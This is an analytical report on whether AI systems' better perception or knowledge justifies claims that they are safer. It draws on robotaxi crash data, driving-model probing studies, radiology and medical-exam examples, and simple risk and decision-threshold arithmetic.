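# Superhuman Perception and Trustworthy Judgment in Safety Arguments for AI

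## What the inference from perception to safety claims

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo reported the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

AI systems can now detect or recall a lot that people miss. The sensors on a driverless car cover every direction at once, image-reading software identifies some diseases on scans at least as well as specialists do, and language models get top marks in medical licensing exams. Regulators, hospitals and the companies that make these systems have to decide whether they are safe enough to use. One common way of deciding is the inference from perception to safety, which holds that a system will act more safely than a person because it has better perception or more knowledge.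 The robotaxi is a small counterexample, since it detected the hazard and went ahead anyway, but a single case is little evidence of how often the inference fails.

In this report, *perception* means detecting, classifying and locating what is present, from sensor data or images. A language model answering a written question has no such input to interpret, so its counterpart to perception is *knowledge retrieval*, which means producing facts learned in training. *Prediction* means estimating what a detected person, vehicle or disease will do next. *Judgment* means choosing what to do, given what the system has detected or knows and what is at stake. The choice may be to wait, abstain or ask for help. A *safety argument* is a claim that a system is acceptably safe, together with the reasoning and evidence for it. Engineers call the fully written-out version a safety case. In *Hit the Road,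 Mac*, his testimony to a US Senate hearing of that name, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), defined a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment".

The order in which these abilities are used matters. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from human-factors engineering, divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to any degree, from not at all to fully.

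| Stage | Driverless car | Software that reads mammograms | Language model giving medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) scan the road | An X-ray machine takes the image | The user types in symptoms |
| Analysing it | Classify the water, estimate its depth | Mark a suspicious area, estimate the chance of cancer | Match the symptoms to diseases |
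| Selecting a decision | Stop, slow down or find another way | Ask the patient back for more tests, or leave her alone | Recommend emergency care, ask another question or decline to answer |
| Carrying it out | Brake and steer | The clinic does this | The user does this |

Perception covers the first stage and part of the second. Prediction and knowledge retrieval belong to the second, and judgment is the third. The model was a tool for choosing what to automate and how far, and one cannot infer from it how well a given machine performs at any stage. But it makes clear that a machine can be excellent at the first two stages and poor at the third.

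### The premises

Written out in full, the inference goes like this:

1. Some of the harm that people cause, on the road or in the clinic, comes from their not seeing or not knowing something.
2. The AI system detects or knows more than a person in the same position.
3. The system acts on what it detects or knows at least as well as that person would. *(This is the missing premise.)*
4. Therefore the system is safer overall than that person.

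People who make this inference usually state 1 and 2 and then go straight to 4, without stating premise 3. But evidence for premise 2 is not by itself evidence for premise 3. An engineer can use a lidar unit's range to work out when a car will register an obstacle, but not what the car will do next. Premise 3 also covers false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a fast road has responded badly to something it detected.

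Premise 3 is stronger than necessary. A system that decided somewhat worse than a person could still be safer if it saw enough that the person would miss. But showing that the gain from better perception exceeds the loss from worse decisions would still require evidence about the system's decisions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has roughly estimated what share of car crashes better perception could prevent. It sorted more than 5,000 police-reported crashes by the kind of mistake the driver had made. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* reports that sensing and perceiving errors, such as distraction, accounted for 24% of the crashes, prediction errors, such as misjudging another vehicle's speed, for 17%, and planning and deciding errors, such as speeding, for 39%. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle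 to eliminate most crashes* (2020) accepts that driverless cars will probably come to identify hazards better than people, but concludes that this alone would not prevent most crashes. If the cars otherwise drove too much like people, they might prevent about a third.

A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers objected that the institute had credited the cars only with avoiding crashes due to perception errors and incapacitated drivers, the technology site Fudzilla reported. The consortium said that the same data make 72% of crashes avoidable if those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws are included. The objection seems fair, since a company can program a car to keep to the speed limit, but it concerns decisions rather than perception. The two sides roughly agree on how many crashes better perception would prevent, and the difference between a third and 72% depends on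 the car's driving decisions. Both figures are also based on the mistakes of human drivers, so neither accounts for crashes that a machine causes and a person would have avoided.

### Who has said it, and how far they went

Few people state the inference explicitly. More often, a speaker mentions superior senses or knowledge along with a conclusion about safety, or about who should do a job, and the listener infers that the first supports the second.

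Jeff Farrah, who heads the trade association of the US driverless-vehicle industry, came close at the same Senate hearing on February 4, 2026. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026) told the senators that driverless vehicles carry sensors "with sensitivities, capabilities, and reaction times well beyond those of a human driver". This sentence comes near the start of a section on the technology as a tool for road safety. The next one credits the sensors with a field of vision that can "detect, track, and react to" people and objects that a human driver could not see. A field of vision cannot react to anything, so the word "react" introduces premise 3 in a sentence about sensors, where it is easy to miss.

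Farrah also said that the vehicles predict what cyclists and motorcyclists will do and respond safely. He gave the example of a truck that detected a pedestrian on a highway at night from more than 130 metres away and changed lanes to give the person room. The example shows that a vehicle can exercise good judgment, but because it is a single success chosen by the industry, it doesn't show how often vehicles do so. Farrah then discussed crash rates. His testimony therefore offers perception as one of several reasons to believe that the vehicles are safe.

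Tesla made a bolder claim in October 2016, when it announced new cameras and other sensors for its cars. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the company advertised "a view of the world that a driver alone cannot access" and linked the hardware to a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's. In the same announcement, Tesla said that cars with the new sensors would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, which cars with the older sensors had, because it still had to calibrate the system.

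The best-known statement in radiology comes from the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the remark into a forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task and a recommendation that training should stop. The forecast is about perception in the sense used here, though Gans calls it "prediction", which for economists includes reading a diagnosis off an image. The recommendation needs something like premise 3, because ending the supply of radiologists makes sense only if whatever reads the scan best can also take over what radiologists do with the reading.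 Hinton did not mention safety in the remark.

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in those ten years and that the country has a shortage of them. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and said that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient.

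Headcounts are poor evidence about safety, although many commentators have treated these as a refutation. Americans have got older, more of them have insurance, and radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Under those conditions, hospitals would probably have hired more radiologists even if software had read every scan better.

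Hinton was partly right about image reading. According to Knowable Magazine, physicians now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a model called CheXNet that, as early as 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa, whom Gans quotes at length, notes that most such models look for a single finding in a single type of image, so premise 2 held for particular questions but not for the scan as a whole. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Much of the rest goes to overseeing examinations, changing how technicians carry out a scan, and advising the doctor who treats the patient, tasks that make up a large part of stage three.

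Some leaders of US health systems are making the argument again, suggesting that AI could replace large parts of radiology if regulations allowed it. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth replies that AI "does not yet replicate judgment", which amounts to denying premise 3. Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, a company whose products assist radiologists, and so has a commercial interest in radiologists not being replaced.

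With language models, the claim rests on knowledge retrieval. On July 14, 2023, the medical AI company OpenEvidence (2023) announced that its system was the first to score above 90% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said that each additional correct answer corresponded to medical knowledge "that could translate into life or death for a patient". In the same statement, he cited an estimate that medical errors were the third leading cause of death in the country and reported that his system made 31% fewer errors on the exam than Google's Med-PaLM 2. Wrong exam answers and mistakes that kill patients are both called errors, but Nadler did not argue that reducing the first would reduce the second.

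He did add the condition that a physician use the system as a "co-pilot", which leaves the decision with a doctor and makes the claim much more modest than the phrase about life and death suggests. The company could also reply that the exam tests decisions as well as facts, as its announcement says. The sample question there is about whether to order blood cultures or an assay for a particular antigen. That is a decision, but someone has already collected the patient's history and listed the options. When OpenEvidence announced a perfect score in August 2025, it wrote mainly about medical education and did not mention deaths.

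### Why it persuades

The inference works fairly well for people. A driver who spots a cyclist early usually also gives the cyclist enough room, because years of driving have trained both perception and judgment. Licensing exams also rely on people developing related abilities together. A medical graduate who passes has also spent time with patients under supervision, so the exam can indicate abilities it doesn't measure directly.

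Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thinks observers carry this habit over to machines. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) he wrote that when people hear that an AI system has performed some task, they credit it with "a general competence that a person performing that same task" would have. He later made this the first of *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the estimate is usually far too high. His example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that could also say where the baby was and how to pick it up, but the program could not.

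Brooks's examples are out of date. Image models learned to locate the baby long ago, and his later claim that language models cannot reason at all is wrong about current systems. His point about observers still holds, because it concerns what they are justified in assuming from a given performance. A system may well have good judgment, but its labeling of a photograph is not evidence of that.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone uses "performance" and "competence" differently from Brooks. For Brooks, competence is the breadth of ability that normally surrounds a skill in a person. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, follows the linguist Noam Chomsky. In this usage, competence is the knowledge inside a system, and performance is what the system does when it has to use that knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies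 the same definitions to language models. Firestone argues that a human and a machine can perform alike for different underlying reasons, which supports Brooks. But most of his article warns against the opposite mistake of reading too much into failures. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They have the knowledge, but poor motor control keeps it from showing.

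This is slightly awkward for both sides of the argument over premise 3. One odd failure does not prove that a system lacks judgment, since a narrow constraint may have kept it from acting on that judgment. But a car that "knows" better and drives on is as dangerous to the people nearby as one that does not know better, so a safety argument has to be about performance. Competence becomes relevant when someone extends the argument to untested situations. Past performance does not cover those situations, so the argument has to rely on a belief about why the system did well before.

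### The argument from measured outcomes

The inference is often made alongside a different argument, that a system is safer because, over a large amount of use, it has led to less harm than people doing the same work. Peña made this second argument in his testimony. Without mentioning sensors, he reported that Waymo's cars had been in ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. He also told the senators that no single metric captures all of a system's safety.

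This argument does not need premise 3, because a crash count reflects the combined result of all four stages. Given enough miles, bad decisions would show up in the figures even if the fleet saw well. The difficulties are whether the comparison with human drivers is fair and whether the record includes enough of the rare conditions, such as a flooded fast road, in which a bad decision could do great harm. Farrah's testimony contains both arguments, with the sensors first and the crash rates two pages later. Rejecting the inference from sensors to safety does not weaken the evidence from crash rates.

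## How detection and decision combine into risk

A crash count adds up harm from every cause. To find out how much of that harm better perception could remove, one has to split it by whether the system detected the hazard. Let m be the probability that the system misses a hazard, h1 the probability of harm after a miss, and h2 the probability of harm after a correct detection. Since a system either misses a hazard or detects it, the probability of harm per encounter is

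m × h1 + (1 − m) × h2

This is ordinary probability and assumes nothing about how the system works. Better perception lowers m. The quality of the system's decisions mostly affects h2, which also depends on anything else that can go wrong after detection, such as a mistaken prediction, weak brakes or another driver's recklessness.

Suppose that h1 is 0.001 and h2 is 0.00001. These are made-up values, under which a missed hazard is a hundred times as dangerous as a detected one but still usually passes without harm. For a million encounters, they give the following numbers of harmful outcomes:

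| | Misses 5% of hazards | Misses 0.1% | Misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after a miss | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm after detection | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 59.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Share of the total that perfect perception would remove | 83% | 9% | – |

Reducing misses lowers total risk much more for a system that misses many hazards than for one that misses few. Halving the number of misses, which is more realistic than eliminating them, cuts the total by 42% for the system that misses 5% of hazards and by less than 5% for the one that misses 0.1%. Halving h2 instead cuts it by 8% and 45%, respectively. This is awkward for a company that bases its safety argument on its sensors, because the more convincingly it shows that its cars miss almost nothing, the more likely it is that most of the remaining harm comes after detection.

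However, that depends on how much more dangerous a miss is than a detection. If h1 were 0.1, a miss would be ten thousand times as dangerous as a detection, and perfect perception would remove 91% of the risk even for the system that misses only one hazard in a thousand.

Some engineers have argued that a designer can bring h2 practically to zero. Weast (2020), in the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for careful driving. One formula calculates a safe following distance from the speeds of two cars, the response time of the rear car and the hardest braking to expect from the front car. Weast concludes that if a car keeps to the formulas, nothing apart from its sensing fails and other road users behave within the assumed limits, "only sensing failures could possibly lead to a safety incident".

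The conclusion follows, but it rests on demanding assumptions. The formulas come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which accepts that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in an accident and aims only for a car that never causes one. A car can still injure a pedestrian without being at fault, so h2 stays above zero. Engineers also have to choose the limits they assume. Weast explains that a car that expected every vehicle ahead to brake like a race car would stay too far back to be of much use. Engineers therefore assume milder braking and accept some risk.

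### A model of hazards at intersections

Five years later, researchers at City St George's, University of London, and at Intel modelled both routes to an accident (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025). *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* describes a car on multi-lane roads that is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and whether it has a hazard to brake for. The researchers estimated how cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers, which include 2,870 cases of someone driving fast between intersections and starting to brake.

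In each of the four braking states, the car may detect the hazard on time, or overlook it and detect it late. Under the model's settings, an overlooked hazard goes unnoticed for an average of 0.8 seconds when the car is driving fast between intersections, and almost three seconds when it is driving slowly through one. The model counts high-speed accidents as serious and low-speed accidents as minor. The researchers had no suitable data on how often a hazard turns into an accident, so they tried a range of values and calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of nonstop driving.

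The researchers first considered each kind of failure alone. When the car missed one hazard in a thousand but always responded correctly to those it detected on time, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1%. When perception was perfect but the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, failed at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, the probability was 1.2%. The paper calls this gap two orders of magnitude, but the figures differ by about one. The comparison is also loose, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they set perception failures as a probability per hazard and policy failures as a rate over time.

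Ten further experiments combined the two kinds of failure. The researchers varied three things:

- the probability of overlooking a hazard, from one in a million to one in ten thousand
- the policy's failure rate after timely detection, either 0.000001 or 0.00001
- its failure rate after late detection, from 0.00001 to 0.001

The ten curves formed two tight groups, one for each value of the driving policy's failure rate when the car has detected the hazard correctly and on time. The other settings made almost no difference, and Popov and colleagues conclude that this failure rate is the dominant factor.

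This result depends heavily on the assumed rates, which made it almost inevitable that the driving policy would dominate the risk. In these ten experiments, an accident can happen only after the car has detected the hazard. In one of them, the policy is a thousand times as likely to fail after late detection as after timely detection, but the car overlooks only one hazard in 100,000. The harm from misses is therefore about 1% of the harm from timely detections, and no other experiment in the set exceeds that percentage.

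Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. The researchers also allowed accidents to happen while a hazard was overlooked, and a tenfold reduction in the policy's failure rates cut the probability of a serious accident only from 1.8% to 0.6%. Judging by common image benchmarks, they describe a miss rate of one in a thousand as probably very optimistic, and they list the chance of overlooking a hazard among the most important factors. If a car overlooked 1% of hazards and a late response were a hundred times as dangerous as a timely one, misses and bad decisions would contribute about equally to the risk. The model makes it plausible that decisions account for most of the risk once perception is excellent, but it cannot show that this is true of any car on the road.

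### When a possible hazard is worth acting on

The formula for harm per encounter leaves out false alarms because it counts only encounters with real hazards. A car that braked for every shadow would have an m of zero but would still be dangerous.

Engineers and doctors use two figures to describe how well a detector tells hazards from everything else. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, so it equals 1 − m. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Most detectors produce a probability or a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a *decision threshold*, the value above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, even with the same sensor and software.

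Where should the threshold be? Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C1 the cost of a needless action and C2 the cost of a missed one. Acting is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Doing nothing is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C2. Acting is therefore better when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

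p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1%. It should therefore stop for something that is 98% likely to be harmless. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Medicine has a more elaborate version that includes the option of finding out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. A driver who slows down to get a better look is doing much the same as a doctor who orders a test.

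Sensors help to estimate p, but they cannot supply C1 and C2. Suppose two cars with identical sensors each put the chance that a shape on the road is a person at 2%. On an empty street, where C1 is 1 and C2 is 99, the threshold is 1% and the car should brake. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, an emergency stop is more dangerous, so C1 might be 5 and C2 might be 95. The threshold is then 5%, and the car should not brake hard. A rear sensor can measure the distance to the lorry, but no measurement can determine how many rear-end collisions are worth risking to save one pedestrian, or how much delay passengers should accept. In a related argument, IIHS said that designers will have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences where the two conflict, for instance by making cars go more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians.

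Better perception makes the relative harm of each kind of error matter less to the car's decision, because as the probability p gets close to 0 or 1, the car makes the same choice at almost any threshold. But a pedestrian whom the car detects perfectly may still step off the kerb or stay put. The car has to predict which, and a sharper camera will only partly reduce that uncertainty.

Needless action can cause harm. Weast says false alarms make rides uncomfortable but will not lead to a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. However, drivers don't always keep that distance. NHTSA investigated hard braking by the driverless vehicles of Zoox, a robotaxi company, and determined that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

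### How better perception changes h2

The worked cases kept h2 fixed while m fell. In practice, a change in perception often changes h2 as well.

Better perception can lower h2 by giving the system more time. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six neural driving models by inserting pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, at points the vehicle would reach within half a second to two seconds, and comparing the paths each model planned with and without the object. In scenes like those it was trained on, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 produced a share of safe plans only 0.2 percentage points higher when it saw a standing pedestrian half a second ahead than when it didn't. At two seconds the gain was 36 points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

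But an operator can also use the extra warning to drive faster. Suppose the system that missed 5% of hazards and had 59.5 harmful outcomes per million encounters gets new sensors that cut its misses to 0.1%, and the operator then raises the speed. If h2 rises to a little under six times its old value, the total returns to 59.5. Good perception can also make up for bad decisions, up to a point. By the same arithmetic, if a person misses 5% of hazards and a machine misses 0.1%, the machine's responses to the hazards it detects could be almost six times as dangerous as the person's before it became the more dangerous driver overall.

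Better perception also gives a system more to react to. In a recall notice for 258 Zoox driving systems, NHTSA (2025) describes vehicles that might brake hard when a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. A person watching the road ahead might well have missed the motorcyclist and kept going, which would have been safer for both. Radiologists face a similar problem with mammograms, since each additional mark on an image could lead them to call a healthy woman back for more tests.

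### Networks with no separate parts

All of this assumes that we can distinguish a failure to detect from a failure to decide. Many newer driving systems are end-to-end neural networks, trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path. Such a network may have no component that identifies a pedestrian and passes the result to a planner. One could then argue that m and h2 do not correspond to anything in the network, and that it makes no sense to ask whether its perception is better than its judgment.

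The objection is partly right, because a diagram of the network doesn't show the value of m. But the formula describes what happens in an encounter, not how engineers arranged the software, and researchers can test whether a network contains information about a hazard. They usually train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read some fact from the network's internal activity, such as where another car will be in two seconds. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information in an accessible form, whether or not it uses it.

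Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed three models: one trained to drive by imitating recorded drivers, one trained by trial and error in a simulator, and one built to predict the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. In the first two, they examined the seconds before a collision. Until about a second before impact, the probe found only weak, diffuse signs of the vehicle the car was going to hit. By the time a clear signal appeared, it was too late to avoid the crash.

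The researchers also altered the models' internal predictions of where another vehicle would go, and used a second probe to check whether the car's own plan changed accordingly. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitator, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error learner and 40 of 64 for the path predictor. When the original prediction was wrong, replacing it with the right one corrected the plan in 20 of 34 cases. This suggests that bad predictions cause some of the bad plans, and that the planning is often sound when the prediction is.

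The study is a limited answer to the objection. Its models receive the positions and speeds of other vehicles as data, not as camera images, so the experiments separate prediction from planning but do not test perception. The models also drive poorly. Even after training on the most data, the imitator hit another vehicle in about 7% of test scenes and the trial-and-error learner in about 2%. Finally, the researchers only read the altered plans with a probe and did not have the cars carry them out.

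Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo 1.5, which works from camera images. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A probe of the model's visual representation could tell the two apart with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the paths the model planned ran into the obstacle.

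The model might have lacked the information, been unable to plan a stop, or had both the information and the ability but given the information too little weight in its plan. The probe made the first explanation unlikely. To test the second, the researchers left the model's weights alone and steered its path generator with the exact position of the obstacle. Collisions with the obstacle fell to 14.5% of paths, all of them in scenes where it was only 8 metres away and there was no room left to stop, so the model was able to brake. Its planned speed depended mostly on how fast it had been going. Removing that history shifted the plan forwards or backwards roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Because the hazards were simulated, the 58.1% is not an estimate of how often such a car would crash, but the experiment does show that the fault was between detection and action.

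Theodoridis and colleagues found the same fault with a different method. Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor write out their reasoning before they plan a path. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, the text mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but in most cases the planned path did not slow enough to avoid a collision. The researchers then retrained another model, ReCogDrive, on scenes with inserted hazards, changing only the part that generates the path and not the part that interprets the images. Detecting the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards, which amounts to a large cut in h2.

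A defender of the objection could reply that ReCogDrive still has a recognisable image-reading part, which a more uniform network would lack. Researchers could not retrain such a network in this way, but they could still compare its plans with and without a hazard, because that requires no access to the inside of the network. Such comparisons also reveal things that ordinary driving scores miss. Over ReCogDrive's three original stages of training, its score on a standard benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at low speeds the benefit it got from seeing a stationary car in its path fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3.

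Probes can also serve as alarms. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained one on the internal activity of three end-to-end driving models to predict collisions, traffic violations and departures from the route within the next two seconds. It scored between 0.83 and 0.87, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An alarm also needs a decision threshold. With the threshold set so that fewer than 5% of uneventful moments triggered a warning, the probe flagged 30% to 56% of the dangerous ones, depending on the driving model.

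## What crash rates and disengagement counts show about driving judgment

Researchers can separate detection from decision when they have a driving model on their own computers, but not for the robotaxis on public roads, because the companies keep that software private. Outsiders have the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and much weaker evidence from California's records of disengagements, in which a car under test switches from automated to manual control.

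### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human behind the wheel) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

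| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the rates, reductions and number of crashes avoided that the page gives. If Waymo's cars had x serious-injury crashes and human drivers would have had b, then b − x = 55. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so x = 0.0518 × b, which makes b about 58 and x about 3. The figures for single cities agree. Phoenix's reduction of 89.5% corresponds to one crash where human drivers would have had 9.5, and San Francisco's 93.86% corresponds to two where they would have had about 33. The other three cities had no crashes,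 where human drivers would have had about 16 in total.

Three crashes are too few to give a precise percentage. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo takes injury severity from the police report and marks it as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time. Three additional serious cases would still leave the reduction at 90%.

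The improvement is uneven across types of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
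| Secondary crash, after an initial one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were intersection crashes, and almost half of those it still had were front-to-rear crashes. The front-to-rear figure includes both crashes in which the robotaxi hit another vehicle and crashes in which another vehicle hit it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, studied 322 California reports of crashes involving various companies' cars in automated mode between 2018 and January 2024. About 59% were rear-end crashes, and the rear of the automated car was damaged most often.

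A car can do little about a driver behind who isn't looking. However, Li and colleagues suspect that automated cars contribute to rear-end crashes by braking faster than the driver behind can and stopping completely where that driver doesn't expect it. If they are right, some of Waymo's 88 front-to-rear crashes also reflect the automated car's judgment.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a benchmark crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and state estimates of how many miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where the robotaxis operate, on the kinds of road that the comparison covers. Then they weight each part of a city by how much the robotaxis drive there. The benchmark for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor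 comparison for either city.

People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. The researchers therefore assume that 32% of human drivers' crashes with any injury go unreported, and raise the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

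The benchmark also counts each vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice in the human rate. This is fair because Waymo's count is also per vehicle. When a robotaxi and a human driver collide, the robotaxi adds one crash to its fleet's record, just as each of two human drivers would add one to theirs.

The most important omission is freeway driving. Waymo says it has driven few miles on freeways and limits the comparison to surface streets. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, as saying that most of the fleet's driving had been on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. A decision that leads to a dented door at that speed could kill someone at 65. The comparison also covers only cities with no appreciable snow and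 does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Less obviously, Waymo's crash counts also omit any crash in which nothing touched the robotaxi. Police databases do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so Waymo leaves these cases out to keep the comparison with human drivers fair. If a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane and two other cars collided while swerving around it, the crash would not count against Waymo. This is the kind of harm one would expect from a car with good perception but poor judgment, though crash counts for human drivers omit such cases too.

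Liu doubts the numbers because Waymo controls which information it shares, and he wants to see controlled experiments. Waymo replies that it publishes the crash identifiers, miles and locations, and that the crash reports are public through NHTSA, so anyone can repeat the analysis. This is a good answer about the crash count, but the data don't show what the cars detected before each crash.

Waymo says that the purpose of the comparison is "not to establish what is or is not a reasonable level of safety", and that, before releasing a new version, it uses its safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough. The crash data then serve as a check on whether the safety case was right.

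### How much of the gain better perception could explain

IIHS's estimate that better perception would prevent about a third of crashes comes from *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), which used a federal survey of 5,471 crashes. According to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022), the crashes happened between 6 a.m. and midnight from 2005 to 2007, and each led to an ambulance call and at least one vehicle needing a tow.

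A crash could involve several kinds of driver error. The researchers assumed that driverless cars would prevent crashes in which the only driver error was in sensing (23%) or in which alcohol, illness or sleep had incapacitated a driver (10%). The other 67% might remain. Speeding played a part in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

Waymo's reductions of 82% and 95% are far above 33%, so sharper sensors and sober driving don't seem to explain all of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the survey is two decades old and covers the whole country, including freeways. It also predates the widespread use of smartphones and leaves out the hours after midnight, when more drivers are drunk. This suggests that distraction and alcohol cause more than a third of today's crashes, which would narrow the gap.

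On the other hand, the gap is more impressive because Waymo operates in harder conditions than the researchers assumed. They imagined a world in which every vehicle drives itself, and IIHS adds that preventing even a third of crashes would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. Waymo's sensors cannot be perfect, and its cars share the road with distracted or drunk people who still run into them.

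A crash rate doesn't show how many crashes follow missed hazards and how many follow detected ones, but neither number can exceed the total. If Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers, then their crashes after a correct detection are at most 18% of the human total. By Mueller and colleagues' figures, up to 67% of human drivers' crashes involve something other than a failure to see or a driver unfit to drive. So even if every Waymo crash came from a bad decision or some other failure after detection, Waymo's cars would still have only about a quarter as many of these crashes as people do.

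This is evidence for premise 3, that the system acts on what it detects at least as well as a person would. It is better evidence than anything an engineer could learn from the sensors.

Much of the gap between 33% and 82%, however, may come from good rules that engineers chose in advance. The self-driving consortium's figure of 72% is based on the assumption that cars obey speed limits and traffic laws, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. The car doesn't have to weigh those choices on the road. Such rules save lives, and they count as judgment in the sense used here because they determine what the car does. But they aren't evidence that the car will choose well when the rules give no answer or when following them is wrong.

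### Rare situations and deaths

An average over 271.3 million miles mostly reflects ordinary traffic. Waymo argues that over this distance its cars regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light, and that its crash rates would be much higher if they handled these badly. This argument is convincing for common situations but much less so for rare ones. We can estimate how much less using a calculation from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation.

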